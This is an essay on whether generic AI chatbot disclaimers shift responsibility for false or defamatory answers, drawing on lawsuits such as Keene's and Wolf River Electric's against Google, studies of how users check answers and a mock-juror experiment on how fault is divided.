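People often say things without vouching for them. If a friend tells you, "I'm only guessing, but I think the shop shuts at six", and you find it closed at half past five, you can't accuse her of misinforming you. Her hedge works because she attached it to that statement and you heard both together. Suppose she had remarked in January that she sometimes gets things wrong, and then in June told you flatly that the shop shuts at six. The January remark makes no difference, because everyone gets things wrong sometimes and people who admit it still assert things, as Makinson's author does in the body of her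 book.

A notice that answers "may include mistakes" is like the January remark. It suggests that the provider is presenting the answers as true, because a false sentence is a mistake only if somebody meant it to be right. Publishers don't warn readers that a novel's plot may include mistakes, because they don't present the plot as true. To cancel the assertion, a provider would have to tell users not to take any of the sentences as true, which few would want to do.

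Google has nevertheless argued that its notices have this effect. The FBI recruited James Keene, then in prison, to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene alleges that Google told users he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that in June 2026 an AI Overview placed him in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence there, so the system probably mixed up the two men. Reason's *Large Libel Models* labels the case "Google-Hallucinated Libel?"

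Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google, in a brief filed on January 12, 2026, told the federal court in Chicago that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that Overviews convey facts. Google also described Overviews as starting points for research. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed question of fact.

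In *Starbuck v. Google*, Adams had refused in July to rely on Google's disclaimer for a similar reason. She did not know how prominent it had been, what it said or whether people researching Starbuck had seen it. These are also the right questions to ask about blame, since a notice can't affect how people understand an answer if they never see it. Neither judge decided what a disclaimer would achieve if users did see it.

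Keene's case also shows how a complaint can make a general notice misleading. He says he complained to Google in May 2025 and Google privately apologized, but false statements about him continued until late September 2026. The allegations in his amended complaint, filed on October 14, remain unproven. If they are true, Google was telling users that an Overview might include mistakes when it had good reason to expect mistakes about Keene in particular.

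A specific warning can do much more than a general one. Before ChatGPT invented the embezzlement case against Mark Walters, it had replied that it could not open the document. Because that reply concerned the summary the user was asking for, it gave the user a reason to doubt all of it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel recommends such warnings in *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), particularly when a model cannot access the requested information. Withholding the summary would still have protected Walters better than any warning.

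### Consent to a risk

A surgeon tells a patient that one in 100 people who have a certain operation suffers nerve damage. She agrees to the operation and suffers the damage. If the surgeon took proper care, he has not wronged her, because she knew what might happen and roughly how likely it was, she could have refused, and the risk was to her own body. Her consent would not cover harm he caused by operating drunk.

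The usual chatbot notice gives no error rate, so users learn much less from it than the patient learned from his surgeon. Somebody might accept a 2% chance of error in a pub quiz and refuse a 30% chance in an answer about a builder's legal history, but the notice is the same for both. Even a user who knows both figures has not agreed to errors that the provider could have removed with an easy check, unless the provider also told her about those errors.

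Providers put more detail in their terms of use. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five large providers' terms from November 2025 and found big differences in how specific they were. They also describe it as well known that users tend not to read such documents. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. Clicking "I agree" is therefore poor evidence that a user knew what was in the terms, even if it may legally bind her to them.

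Users also differ in how freely they take the risk. Someone who opens ChatGPT has at least chosen to use a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview appears above search results to a user who may have been looking for a web page. So the argument from consent is weaker for Overviews, even if the notice is worded identically.

A provider could get closer to real consent by publishing error rates for different kinds of question and showing the relevant rate beside each answer. If a user reads that the system gets three in ten questions about small firms' lawsuits wrong and uses the answer anyway, she has little to complain about on her own behalf.

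### A duty to check

A provider can't impose a duty on its users just by announcing it. If a restaurant put up a sign asking diners to check their soup for glass, it would still be responsible for keeping glass out of the soup. Whether the diners share the responsibility depends on how easily they could find the glass and how easily the kitchen could have kept it out.

Some users have a duty to check what a system tells them, regardless of any warning notice. A lawyer who signs a brief has to make sure that the cases in it exist, and an editor has to verify an accusation of theft before publishing it. A warning gives them one less excuse, but it doesn't reduce the provider's responsibility, because two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm. If a mechanic forgets to tighten a wheel and the driver ignores the wobble, neither is excused by the other's negligence.

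For ordinary questions, the issue is whether checking is worth the effort. The chatbot in the earlier comparison of four suppliers gives 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 are false. It flags 10,000 answers, including 1,500 of the false ones. Suppose checking an answer takes three minutes.

| What users check | Time spent | False answers found | Time per false answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 5,000 hours | 2,000 | 2.5 hours |
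| Only flagged answers | 500 hours | 1,500 | 20 minutes |
| Only unflagged answers | 4,500 hours | 500 | 9 hours |

Following a general notice takes users two and a half hours for every error they find, and most people would sensibly refuse to spend that long on trivia. The flags let them find three-quarters of the errors in a tenth of the time. It is therefore much fairer to criticize a user who ignores a flag than one who ignores a notice at the bottom of every page.

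The warning "Check important info" leaves the user to decide what matters. That is reasonable advice, but whether a claim is important is a separate question from whether it is doubtful. A user can usually tell that a dose of medicine is important without being able to tell which of ten confident sentences about the medicine is invented. The system may have some evidence about that which she lacks.

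### Do users check?

Available evidence suggests that most people don't open the sources. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of browsing data from hundreds of users. They clicked on an ordinary search result on about 15% of visits when Google showed no AI summary and about 8% when it did. When there was a summary, they clicked on a link inside it on only about 1% of visits. Even if all those clicks were attempts to check the summary, people left it unchecked on more than nine in ten visits.

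These figures come from observing ordinary searches, so they don't prove that the summaries caused the drop in clicks. Google tends to show summaries for questions, and someone who asks when a bridge opened may need only a date. Many unchecked answers will also have been true and unimportant. But the figures undermine any defense that assumes users normally follow the links.

Pew's data don't show whether anyone had noticed the warning. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, comes closer to testing what warnings do. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. The improvement seemed to come from relying less on the engine's wrong answers, although people still relied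 on them too much. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

So users do respond to a warning inside an answer, and its wording matters. But the experiment did not compare these phrases with a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen, and participants may read more carefully than people at home. The provider also still has to make the system hedge in the right places. A model that is confidently wrong won't produce the phrase when the user most needs it, and if a model hedges every sentence, its warnings soon become no more informative than a general notice.

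Providers may have been dropping warnings from answers. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked successive generations of language models 500 medical questions and checked the answers for any statement that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. About 26% of answers contained one in 2022, and fewer than 1% did in 2025. Some of this decline may be harmless, because newer models make fewer errors and a disclaimer on every medical answer doesn't help users identify which ones to doubt. But a provider that has removed these warnings has less justification for blaming a patient who trusted what she read.

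### Promoting answers and disowning them

Davidson and colleagues describe a conflict between OpenAI's terms on health and its products. According to the terms, OpenAI does not intend its services to be used to diagnose or treat illness. But in January 2026, it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Davidson and colleagues see a similar tension at Anthropic, which launched Claude for Healthcare the same month although its terms classify health care as a high-risk use that requires human oversight.

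Anthropic's position is easier to defend. A company can sell a tool for risky work and insist that a professional supervise it, as makers of surgical instruments do. OpenAI can reply that its announcement also said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it. Helping someone prepare questions for a doctor does differ from telling her whether she needs one, but a worried person at home may not know when she has moved from the first to the second, and the chatbot will probably answer either way.

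We can test a disclaimer by asking what a user would do if she believed both it and the advertisement. If a company promotes a chatbot for drafting letters and warns against relying on it for tax advice, she can use it for letters and get tax advice elsewhere. But if the company promotes quick answers to any question and warns against believing them, she must either ignore the warning or check every answer and lose the speed she was promised. This is why the Munich court thought that the checking Google's argument relied on would defeat the purpose of Overviews.

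*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, contrasts a phone company, which carries whatever its customers say and isn't liable for it, with a newspaper, which chooses its words and is liable for them. On this account, internet companies have long claimed to be whichever suits them at the time. A provider does something similar if it takes credit for the chatbot's good answers and treats the bad ones as the user's problem. It may offer a modest product or an ambitious one, but it should accept the responsibility that goes with the one it advertises.

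### People who agreed to nothing

All three defenses concern the user. Wolf River Electric was not using Google when the AI Overview displayed the claim that the Minnesota Attorney General had sued the company, and it had not read any notice, accepted any risk or asked any question.

PPC Land reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the Attorney General over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River sued on March 11, 2025, in Ramsey County, Minnesota. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company alleges documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages. The case, now back in state court, was still pre-trial in February 2026.

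A warning could have helped Wolf River only by changing what the customers did. If a notice had persuaded every one of them to read the Attorney General's press release, the firm would have lost nothing. A provider can therefore cite a warning in its defense against a third party as a partly effective precaution, like a fence around a building site, but not as an agreement. If only a few people in a hundred follow the links, the warning gives third parties very little protection.

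The customers mostly did not wrong Wolf River by failing to check the claim. A homeowner choosing between installers may drop one on a slight suspicion, and doesn't owe each firm an investigation. One customer cancelled even after the chief executive had denied the story, but a firm that had cheated people would deny it too. Google's four links also made the claim look researched.

Other users owe more to the people they read about, because they hold more power over them or spread the claim further. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* mentions the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac, who alleges that a false Overview led to the cancellation of one of his concerts. An organizer should at least ask a performer about an accusation before canceling his booking because of it. If the organizer doesn't, the performer has a complaint against the organizer too, but this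 doesn't weaken his complaint against the provider.

A third party who is also a user can appear to have consented to falsehoods about them. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Quinn Emanuel quotes the result, which describes the educator's career and then, after a "however", the other man's 18-year sentence. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, which it could do only if Battle had agreed to arbitrate. But agreeing to a company's procedure for settling disputes does not mean agreeing to let Microsoft tell strangers that he had levied war against the United States.

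### Where mock jurors move the blame

The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" refers to the program and the user but not the company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people divide fault in a similar way. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidental harms involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

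The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Jurors did so in nearly 40% of judgments about the leaked manuscript but under 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. Those who thought everyday AI systems have minds were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

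Nguyen and colleagues then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had first given identical figures for the leaked manuscript responded quite differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, the same for all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
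| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One raised the victim and user and lowered the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the AI's whole share should go to the company, some of it went astray in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If scaling up everyone's share is acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95, or 27%. (Two judgments had put all the fault on the AI and left nothing to scale.)

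The lower figure is better evidence of misplaced blame. The percentages have to add up to 100, so when the AI is excluded, somebody's share must rise even if nobody seems more careless than before. The participant who scaled up the shares had not changed their mind about anyone. But the one who raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% had learned only that an AI can't be legally at fault, which is no evidence that the victim had been careless.

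Suppose the victim lost $100,000 and the law makes each party pay for its own share. If the company takes over the AI's 15%, the victim can claim $90,000, of which the company owes $55,000. On the last participant's figures, the victim can claim $75,000, of which the company owes $30,000. If the user has no money, the victim gets $30,000 instead of $55,000 because of a shift that had nothing to do with anyone's conduct.

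Even the 27% may overstate the problem. Nobody repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have reconsidered, or answered inconsistently as people do in surveys. The mock jurors also worked without lawyers or group deliberation, on four short stories, none of which involved a false accusation. Overall, their judgments made reasonable sense. When two parties had both accidentally contributed to a harm, the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random.

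In the weight-loss case, a man with kidney problems followed a plan that a friend had obtained from a chatbot, and ignored its recommendation to see a doctor. The mock jurors gave him 64% of the fault on average, although Nguyen and colleagues had written the story to suggest about 50%. Every version of the story included the recommendation, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Still, this sort of warning deserves some weight, because it was advice to a particular person about what to do about a particular risk. One participant nevertheless asked whether the company could have trained the system to ask about existing illnesses first.

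Who should bear the AI's share of the blame depends on what the juror meant by it. One participant blamed the AI for deleting files but added that it could do so only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". That share belongs to whoever set the parameters. If nobody could have prevented the deletion at a reasonable cost, the share reflects bad luck and nobody should be blamed for it, though the company may still owe compensation. The user should bear it only for something the user did, such as ignoring a flag. Viscusi's mock jurors seemed too ready to punish companies for weighing risks, while some of these participants blamed a company too little because a machine had directly caused the harm.

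Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect everything she is owed from any one of them. In the example, she could recover the full $75,000 from the company even if the user had no money. One worry is that jurors would invent a little fault in a rich company to make it pay. In the final part of the experiment, participants learned how various rules turned their percentages into money, and few changed their findings in ways that altered the outcome.

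The proposal would not address the $15,000 that the victim lost when the last participant raised her own share of the fault, nor would it apply to a company that the jury had found blameless. The first protection for someone in Wolf River's position is the simpler rule that a firm should bear no fault for a false answer it neither produced nor used.
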